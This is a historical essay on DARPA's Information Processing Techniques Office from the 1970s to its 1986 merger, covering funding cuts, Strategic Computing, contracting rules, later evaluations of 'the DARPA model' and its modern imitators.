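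Licklider later took some of the blame. He thought Heilmeier had wanted to understand artificial intelligence the way he understood liquid crystals, and wished he had been patient enough to give Heilmeier a physicist's presentation. Licklider left in 1975. IPTO's directors had usually picked their own successors, but Heilmeier chose Licklider's deputy, Colonel David Russell, a physicist. The artificial intelligence laboratories resisted the appointment because Russell was not one of them, then learned to work with him.

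### How deep were the cuts?

According to a popular story, DARPA decided to teach artificial intelligence researchers a lesson by cutting their contracts from $2 million a year to almost nothing. The story comes from Hans Moravec, a Stanford graduate student in the 1970s, who told the writer Daniel Crevier that people at DARPA had talked in those terms. His account was secondhand and described what DARPA intended to do. The reference article *AI winter* counts 1974 to 1980 as one of the field's two major winters, and lists DARPA's frustration with the speech program as a smaller episode.

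The budget figures show a much smaller decline. Roland and Shiman say Heilmeier held IPTO's total budget flat. Basic research made up about 60 percent of it at the start of the 1970s and 42 percent in the budget for 1980. If the total stayed level, basic research lost about 30 percent of its money, and inflation reduced the value of the rest. Roberts also remembered the budget dipping for a few years after he left in 1973, and the National Research Council reports that Pentagon funding for mathematics and computer science reached a two-decade low in 1975.

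Some of the shift may have been relabeling, since Roberts had moved projects between categories to suit Congress. Heilmeier may also have continued a shift that was already well under way. The National Research Council says that 6.2 money was already more than half of IPTO's budget in the early 1970s, which conflicts with Roland and Shiman's figure of 40 percent.

These figures do not support a collapse of the whole field, but because they cover all of computing, they cannot rule out that one artificial intelligence laboratory lost nearly all its funding. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that the artificial intelligence community grew steadily through the 1970s. More researchers sharing a flat or shrinking budget could well have felt poorer even as their field grew.

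### Kahn's recovery

Robert Kahn came to IPTO in 1972 to run a program that Congress eliminated almost immediately. He stayed to work on computer networks and got on well under Heilmeier. The two had been graduate students together at Princeton, and the military had obvious uses for networks that could reach ships, aircraft and moving troops.

Heilmeier decided in August 1977 to leave for industry. His successor, Robert Fossum, told DARPA that they set the handover for December because Heilmeier wanted to still be director when a particular technical event took place. Fossum was less pessimistic than Heilmeier about artificial intelligence, and he wanted Kahn to run IPTO. Kahn agreed on condition that the budget grow, and took over in August 1979. The National Research Council says that when Kahn became IPTO director, his main instruction from Heilmeier was to push artificial intelligence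 toward something useful. Heilmeier had left more than a year and a half earlier, so the council must have the date or the person wrong.

Kahn's main goal was to restore funding for basic research, known as 6.1 money. When he took over, this funding still fell short of demand, and DARPA's total funding, adjusted for inflation, was below its 1970 level. Roland and Shiman say that IPTO's budget then rose from a low in 1979 to $82 million by 1982.

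His program in very large scale integration (VLSI), the design of chips with many thousands of transistors, revived some earlier practices. DARPA chose the area but let researchers decide much of the content. It favored broad proposals under a single principal investigator, gave weight to track records, and let researchers publish freely even when their work had only indirect military use. The National Research Council puts the program's funding at over $93 million in 1982. That is more than Roland and Shiman's figure for the whole office, so it probably includes money from elsewhere in DARPA or from more than one year.

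### Strategic Computing and the robot vehicle

Kahn's largest program, Strategic Computing, shifted funding further away from the universities. Nearly half of the money went directly to industry, and the plan set dates for expected breakthroughs. DARPA presented the program to Congress in 1983 as a $600 million effort in microelectronics, faster computers and artificial intelligence. Kahn and Robert Cooper, DARPA's director since 1981, argued that the United States was losing its lead to Japan, whose government had started a "Fifth Generation" computer project.

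Three demonstrations were to show what the research could do: an assistant that would respond to a fighter pilot's spoken commands, a set of programs to advise naval commanders, and the Autonomous Land Vehicle, which would use visual sensors to find its way across hostile terrain.

In *A Note on the Changing Faces of (D)ARPA*, Gilliam (2025) describes how the vehicle project went wrong. Martin Marietta, the main contractor, pressed DARPA to define exact intermediate benchmarks and then found ways to meet them with as little new technology as possible. Many of the university researchers cared more about algorithms that were interesting as basic research than about making the vehicle work, and their software often failed when engineers put it on a real machine. DARPA dropped Martin Marietta after the first phase, and the work continued mainly at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Raj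 Reddy had built a group that valued both new research and practical engineering.

Martin Marietta had "midterm exams" of the kind Heilmeier wanted, and it passed them without serving the project's purpose. The university researchers had the opposite problem. They had kept much of their freedom and used it for work that did not help the vehicle. DARPA got what it wanted when it found one group interested in both the research and the vehicle. That approach was closer to how IPTO had chosen its centers in the 1960s.

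Strategic Computing also had critics among the researchers it funded. Some disliked the emphasis on demonstrations, and some feared that a robot weapon might one day fire on its own. A few artificial intelligence researchers later called the 1980s "years of distraction," because concrete promises had tied them to narrow goals. Saul Amarel, who followed Kahn as head of IPTO, defended the approach, saying the aim was to build on 20 or 25 years of research and create an artificial intelligence industry, much as the country had once created an aeronautical one.

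### When a phone call became a risk

The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 changed IPTO's daily routine more than any earlier rule. DARPA had to open far more of its contracts to competing bids. Under a related requirement, agencies had to announce any purchase above $10,000 in a government newspaper, the *Commerce Business Daily*, and wait 30 days for bids before negotiating.

The act also limited contact between procurement officers and potential contractors. Roland and Shiman, whom Gilliam quotes, call such contact "the taproot" of a program manager's success. Once the researchers were legally competitors for the same award, phone calls that used to lead to proposals could look like collusion.

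When Ronald Ohlander organized the computer vision research for Strategic Computing, he could still gather researchers to help write the overall plan, but he could not discuss with them who would do which part. He could not be sure that the contract winners would work well together, and he had never worked with some of the companies. He wrote contracts that required everyone to share information. He also divided the program into two phases so that DARPA could drop an uncooperative contractor after two years.

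Stephen Squires, another DARPA manager, found a way to restore some of the lost discussion with researchers. An ordinary request for proposals (RFP) describes what the government wants and asks who will supply it. Squires instead announced a broad area of interest and invited people to propose work in it, a method someone described as "a cross between an RFP and a fishing expedition." It developed into the broad agency announcement. DARPA could again receive ideas it had not thought of, from anyone who read the notice. But the announcement could not replace months of private discussion about a single proposal. Awards that had once taken days or weeks increasingly took months.

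Program managers disagreed about how much this mattered. Paul Losleben, who had run the VLSI program since 1981, said that he had twice his former budget and "was accomplishing less because I had lost the freedom to build the program." Ohlander complained mainly that he had to hire more staff. His budget had grown from $14 million to $55 million, and he thought he had gained more opportunities from the extra money than he had lost to the paperwork.

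Ohlander's budget had nearly quadrupled while Losleben's had doubled, which probably explains part of the difference. Both men could also be right, because Losleben was talking about his freedom to shape a field with the people in it, and Ohlander about how much research he could support.

Contractors were generally unhappy. Frank Heart and Alexander McKenzie of BBN, who had both worked on the ARPANET, complained in 1990 that new rules were making such projects harder. Heart pointed out that the network had gone from contract to working equipment in nine months. McKenzie wanted officials to require accountability for results "rather than accountability for the pennies," though he accepted that closer control of spending made more sense on multimillion-dollar projects. The ARPANET is a better argument against rules that govern each purchase once work has started than against competition, because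 BBN had won the contract against other bidders. McKenzie recalled that BBN had picked a Honeywell computer that was good enough, without spending three more months taking bids.

Researchers at departments outside IPTO's favored group had the most to gain from the new rules. They had never received the office's phone calls about funding and had long complained that it overlooked them. Now they could at least learn from a public notice that money was available.

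### The end of the office

Kahn moved applications into a separate Engineering Applications Office in 1984 so that DARPA could manage them differently from basic research. Amarel, who took over IPTO in September 1985, thought the two offices were competing needlessly for resources. In June 1986 DARPA merged them into a new Information Science and Technology Office, with Amarel as its director, and IPTO ceased to exist.

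Telepolis presents the merger as the end of a long retreat from basic research that began under congressional pressure in the 1970s. Allen Newell regretted the loss of directors like IPTO's, who had mostly been computer scientists whom researchers regarded as equals and could argue with. He saw little of that in the people then at DARPA. But the merger was less of a break than either account suggests. Amarel, a computer scientist, had wanted it because separating basic research from applications had not worked, and he stayed in charge for another 17 months.

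## What later assessments found, 1975–2026

### Histories of the office

In 1975 outside consultants wrote the first long assessment of DARPA's work, a history the agency had commissioned because so little official record existed. The files had large gaps, especially before 1967, so the consultants relied heavily on interviews with former directors and managers. IPTO was only one of the programs they covered.

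Nearly everyone they interviewed remembered ARPA as a high point of their career, but the senior people were modest about results. Few of them would say that a technology existed only because of ARPA. They usually said the agency had brought some things forward by a few years. Jack Ruina, who had hired Licklider, guessed that ARPA had done better than the military services, but he gave it about a C minus when he compared its results with what the money could have bought.

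Staff below the top level said that ARPA was good at spending money but often didn't know what it had bought. Research reports piled up unread. One manager from the late 1960s admitted that he found it easier to fund new projects than to end inherited ones, partly because he expected to return to work among the same researchers. The behavioral science office, which Licklider had once run alongside IPTO, planned to support centers of excellence for two to five years and then evaluate them. The directors who made this plan left long before the evaluations were due, and nobody carried them out. Although this was a different office, IPTO's directors also left every few years, and several came from research groups that IPTO funded.

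The fullest study of IPTO itself is *Transforming Computer Technology*, a 1996 book by Arthur Norberg and Judy O'Neill. In Norberg's summary, IPTO succeeded largely because it recruited able researchers as staff and let them promote research, take advice and run the office as they saw fit. He credits the freedom of these managers in the Pentagon, whereas McCarthy and other grant holders praised the freedom of the laboratories. Norberg also says IPTO's programs had specific objectives and were not general support for computing.

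Gilliam (2025) writes that IPTO asked its centers for particular applied work, but that its block grants also left them a good deal of money for their own interests. Gilliam gives no figures for how much was left over, but this description fits Roberts's account of his yearly negotiations with MIT better than either full control or full freedom would.

The National Research Council warned in 1999 against treating management as the key to ARPA's success in computing. It thought the management style mattered for its "light touch", meaning little red tape, quick decisions, and managers who knew the field well enough not to need close monitoring. But a light touch is also a way of managing, so the warning is mainly useful against the idea that another agency could get the same results by copying ARPA's procedures.

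These histories are less independent of one another than they look. The National Research Council's chapter cites the 1975 history, the Norberg and O'Neill book and a 1989 interview with Robert Taylor. Gilliam calls his piece personal notes, and he draws on the same oral histories and on Roland and Shiman. Russell attributes the remark that a manager with a good idea had only two people to convince to Al Blue, while the National Research Council cites Taylor's interview for it. A reader of both could mistake this for separate testimony from two people.

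### Studies of a later DARPA

Much of the evidence now cited for "the DARPA model" comes from the years after 1986, when IPTO no longer existed. Fuchs's *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* (2010) uses more than 50 interviews to examine DARPA's Microsystems Technology Office between 1992 and 2008. She wanted to know whether the agency had lost its character under Tony Tether, its director from 2001, as many computer scientists complained.

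Fuchs found that the program managers' basic methods had survived. Before 2001 they brought leading academics together to discuss new directions, gave small sums to people working on related ideas, and made them share early results at workshops. DARPA's support then helped persuade companies and other agencies that the work was worth funding. Under Tether the managers used similar methods with a different group, linking established suppliers to universities and start-ups. She calls this "embedded network governance," meaning that officials steer a technology by changing who works with whom.

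IPTO's meetings of principal investigators served some of the same purposes, so her account may help explain the earlier office too. But it covers only four semiconductor technologies in one office, and although it explains how managers exerted influence, it doesn't measure whether the technologies did better as a result.

Michael Piore and two colleagues at MIT tried to measure results in a 2015 comparison of DARPA and NSF, which Bonvillian, Van Atta and Windham reprinted in *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies* (2019). Piore's team asked DARPA for a list of projects and names, but the agency refused, saying that the right test was its contribution to the armed forces, which is very hard to define. The team instead used MIT's records to link outside research awards from 1997 to 2008 with patents, licenses and new companies.

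| MIT awards, 1997–2008 | DARPA | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| Number of awards | 519 | 2,988 |
| Total funding | $1,090 million | $1,671 million |
| Awards leading to a patent | 12.9% | 3.0% |
| Funding per patent | $7.12 million | $6.48 million |
| Associated start-ups | 20 | 20 |
| Funding per start-up | $54.5 million | $83.6 million |

Piore and his colleagues wrote that DARPA did better than every other agency on all these measures. Their own figures do not support this. DARPA's awards were far more likely to lead to a patent, but they were also almost four times as large as NSF's on average. Both NSF and the Navy produced more patents per dollar. DARPA did lead in start-ups per dollar, though that result is based on 20 companies.

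The figures also come from a single university that had been among DARPA's favorites for decades, so they cannot show what the agency's money would have achieved at a department it had never supported. The authors called the results preliminary and put more weight on their interviews with MIT professors and with current and former officials.

In *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019), Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues expect the ARPA model to suit research with a defined mission, on a technology early in its development, in a field where the existing system of funders and firms is working poorly. They define the model's core as administrative flexibility and program directors with the authority to design programs, choose projects and manage them actively. The paper does not estimate how much any ARPA achieved.

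Computing in 1962 met all of these conditions. The Pentagon wanted better command and control, interactive computing had barely begun, and NSF was just opening its first computing program. IPTO therefore illustrates the theory well but is a weak test of it, because its record cannot show how the same methods would have worked in an older field.

### Large groups and trained people

The best argument for IPTO's approach is that some research needed a large team. Taylor could not remember funding a single person's work. He thought an individual could find support in many places, while universities rewarded individual projects and made it hard to build whole systems. NSF's peer review worked well for individuals but was unlikely to lead to funding for a large team.

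Project MAC produced benefits, some of them indirectly. It built its second time-sharing system, Multics, with General Electric and Bell Laboratories from 1965 to 1969. Bell withdrew in 1969 because a commercial product was still years away. Two Bell researchers, Kenneth Thompson and Dennis Ritchie, then developed Unix, a much simpler operating system based on Multics, partly because Multics had frustrated them. Unix became more popular than Multics, which IPTO had funded. Time-sharing was also a business by 1967, with 20 firms competing for about $20 million in sales.

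Large groups also trained people. A multiyear contract gave doctoral students some security, and IPTO held separate conferences for graduate students so that they would know one another as well as their professors knew each other. According to Norberg, veterans of IPTO projects worked on the Alto, an early personal computer at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, and the Alto's graphics later influenced Apple's machines. He adds that Sun Microsystems and Silicon Graphics built their workstations on government-supported research at Berkeley and Stanford.

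Other kinds of federal contracts also spread trained people. SDC had trained more than 10,000 employees by 1963, and 6,000 of them had moved to other businesses. It had a policy of not matching outside salary offers. Engineering Research Associates, a Navy contractor in St. Paul, did mostly task-oriented work, and one participant said it had nothing of a university atmosphere. The company gave Seymour Cray, later the best-known designer of supercomputers, his first job, and a computer industry grew up around it in Minnesota.

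A loose contract was therefore not needed to start an industry or supply it with skilled people. The stronger claim for IPTO is that its people had spent years using interactive computers when few others could, and that they took this experience to companies that still had to decide what a computer should be like.

### Who paid for the concentration

According to Gilliam, researchers at departments without a center grant complained that IPTO had unfairly overlooked them. Taylor answered that ARPA had no duty to consider geography. He said its task was to advance defense technology, and it could be elitist because NSF was responsible for supporting science across the country. NSF did take on much of that responsibility. By 1970 it had committed $66 million to university computing centers, and from 1968 to 1970 it put another $12.3 million into training, course development and computer-assisted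 instruction.

This is a good defense of concentration, but it does not show that IPTO chose the right places. Licklider and Roberts both worked largely within a familiar circle. Utah became a leading center for graphics after IPTO backed David Evans there, which suggests that other universities could have done well with similar support. Utah's case also shows that the circle was not completely closed, although Evans was already an IPTO contractor when he moved there.

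Concentration also created a problem for graduates. According to the National Research Council, ARPA trained generations of young researchers but did little to help them continue that work at other universities. A new professor elsewhere might have no large group to join and no machine like the one he had used for his thesis.

The small circle of centers that made the training possible also limited where graduates could use it. The council saw a benefit in this, because graduates who could not expect a research career in the same setting took its tools and methods into new, nonmilitary uses, which spread the methods faster. It called this an indirect and possibly unintended consequence. The country may well have gained, but that was little help to graduates who had wanted to stay in the field, and the council does not say how many left.

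Some also feared that IPTO was so large that military needs were setting the agenda for the whole field. It spent about $15 million in 1965, far more on computing than agencies such as ONR. Gilliam replies that the early directors believed whatever was good for the country would be good for the military. They paid for the research they found most promising and assumed the Pentagon would benefit somehow.

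The record of the 1960s mostly supports him, but it also shows that the directors' own interests narrowed the agenda, more clearly than any general's request did. Time-sharing, graphics and networks each grew when a director cared about them, while Roberts stopped paying MIT for work on compilers. NSF was meanwhile supporting compilers, algorithms and the theory of computation, so the field was less exposed to one person's taste than it would have been with a single funder. After 1970 the complaint about military needs carried more weight, as Congress and then Heilmeier pressed for clearer defense uses.

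Licklider himself raised the further problem that ARPA's money gave other funders a reason to hold back. NSF's spending is partly consistent with this. In 1967 its new computing office had $12.8 million, but $11.3 million went to university computing services, which left little for research. When Pentagon support for basic research shrank in the early 1970s, NSF more than doubled its spending on basic computing research, as would be expected if it had been leaving the field to ARPA.

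NSF had started paying for university computing centers in 1956, six years before IPTO existed, so ARPA cannot have caused NSF's preference for them. ONR and ARPA were dividing the work, with ONR giving small contracts to promising researchers whom ARPA later supported on a larger scale. Licklider was probably right that ARPA's presence kept some other money away, but nobody has estimated how much.

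### Would it have happened anyway?

IPTO's successes alone cannot show that its methods worked, though its admirers often cite them as proof. Piore and his colleagues identified this problem when they examined an earlier study of DARPA by Richard Van Atta and two coauthors, published in three volumes in 1990 and 1991. The study described about 40 projects, chosen largely because enough information survived to evaluate them. It included most of the projects behind DARPA's reputation but omitted those that DARPA had considered and rejected, or started and abandoned.

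A list like this cannot give a success rate, since nobody knows how many projects it leaves out. It also cannot show whether the successful projects shared anything that other DARPA projects lacked. If the abandoned projects also had brilliant managers, long contracts and little paperwork, those features do not explain success.

The same bias affects the history of IPTO. People gave interviews about the ARPANET because it became the Internet, and the researchers with the best stories had usually received IPTO funding. The ILLIAC IV is a partial exception. Historians can study this troubled project because it was too large and expensive to forget. Smaller failures within a block grant might have left no trace, particularly since Roberts expected the centers to deal with weak projects themselves.

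Technology was also improving quickly regardless of who paid for the research. Companies were replacing vacuum tubes with transistors, and IBM opened its own large research center in 1961. Norberg credits IPTO with a great deal, but he says that in time-sharing its researchers joined a development already under way and sped it up. He makes a much larger claim about artificial intelligence, which he says "virtually owes its progress" to IPTO. That claim is easier to believe because IPTO paid for most of the university research in the field, but this also means there is no comparable body of research with other funding to test it against.

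ARPA's other offices offer an imperfect comparison. They had the same flexible money, short chain of approval and agency directors, but their results varied widely. Project AGILE, the agency's counterinsurgency research in Southeast Asia, went badly enough that even a sympathetic verdict on it was "glorious failure." The comparison shows that the agency's freedoms were not enough by themselves to produce good results. It does not show that the field of research decided the outcome, because the offices also differed in staff.

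A proper test of IPTO's effect would compare similar departments, some that it funded and others that it passed over for reasons unrelated to their quality. IPTO instead looked for the strongest people and gave them the best equipment, so the later eminence of MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon reflects both their head start and the money. The evidence best supports the modest view of the officials interviewed in 1975, that ARPA brought good ideas forward by some years. Even a few years could matter a great deal for a technology that so many other people went on to use.

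### What the imitators copied

Governments have nevertheless tried to copy the agency. A guide from the think tank IFP, last updated in January 2024, lists American versions for intelligence (IARPA, founded in 2006), energy (ARPA-E, created in 2007 and first funded in 2009), health (ARPA-H, 2022) and infrastructure (ARPA-I, 2023). Germany set up SPRIND in 2019. Britain announced its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in 2021 and formally established it in 2023.

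In fiscal year 2023, ARPA-H had a budget of $1.5 billion and ARPA-E had $470 million, compared with about $4 billion for DARPA. AgARDA, an agricultural counterpart, had no money. Congress authorized it in 2018, but it still did not exist when IFP updated its guide.

The usual explanation of the model centers on the program manager. Issues in Science and Technology's *A New Model for Philanthropy?* credits DARPA's success to empowered managers who find the best groups to carry out a new technical vision. At the later DARPA, according to Piore and his colleagues, a manager usually arrives with a specific technology in mind and often spends a year or more reading, visiting researchers and holding meetings about it. The manager then writes a plan, invites proposals for its parts, and sends them to chosen reviewers, but makes the final decision alone.

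In the IPTO of the 1960s, by contrast, Gilliam points out that direction usually came from the office director, and many program managers carried out somebody else's vision. This had practical advantages. In the early 1980s, Robert Kahn thought that artificial intelligence needed computers about a thousand times more powerful, and he saw three possible routes: better chips, new kinds of software, and machines with many processors working in parallel. He could fund all three, including the ones he thought unlikely to succeed. In an office where each manager follows a personal vision, an unpromising route would be funded only if a manager believed in it.

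The imitators have also adopted the controls that IPTO's researchers disliked. ARPA-H publishes its own version of Heilmeier's questions. An agency that runs projects by these questions is following the DARPA of 1975 and later more closely than the office that funded Project MAC, though the questions may be sensible ones for a public agency to ask.

The imitators have mostly not copied IPTO's long-term support of whole laboratories. IFP's *Fund Organizations Not Projects* (2022) proposes something closer to it, but for independent research organizations, whereas IPTO's main centers were at universities. It argues that research goes better when the people who design it also control the money, and it cites former DARPA director Arati Prabhakar, who gave this as a reason for the success of empowered program managers. At IPTO, the office director and the heads of the centers shared that control,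 so an agency that empowers only its program managers copies only part of the arrangement.

ARIA also funds early-stage technologies, from programmable plants to robot hardware and climate monitoring. Norberg's history suggests that such work might take many years to judge fairly. IPTO funded the basic work in computer graphics in the 1960s and 1970s, but industry did not exploit it widely until the 1980s. On that timetable, ARIA, founded in 2023, would have its first comparable results around 2040.
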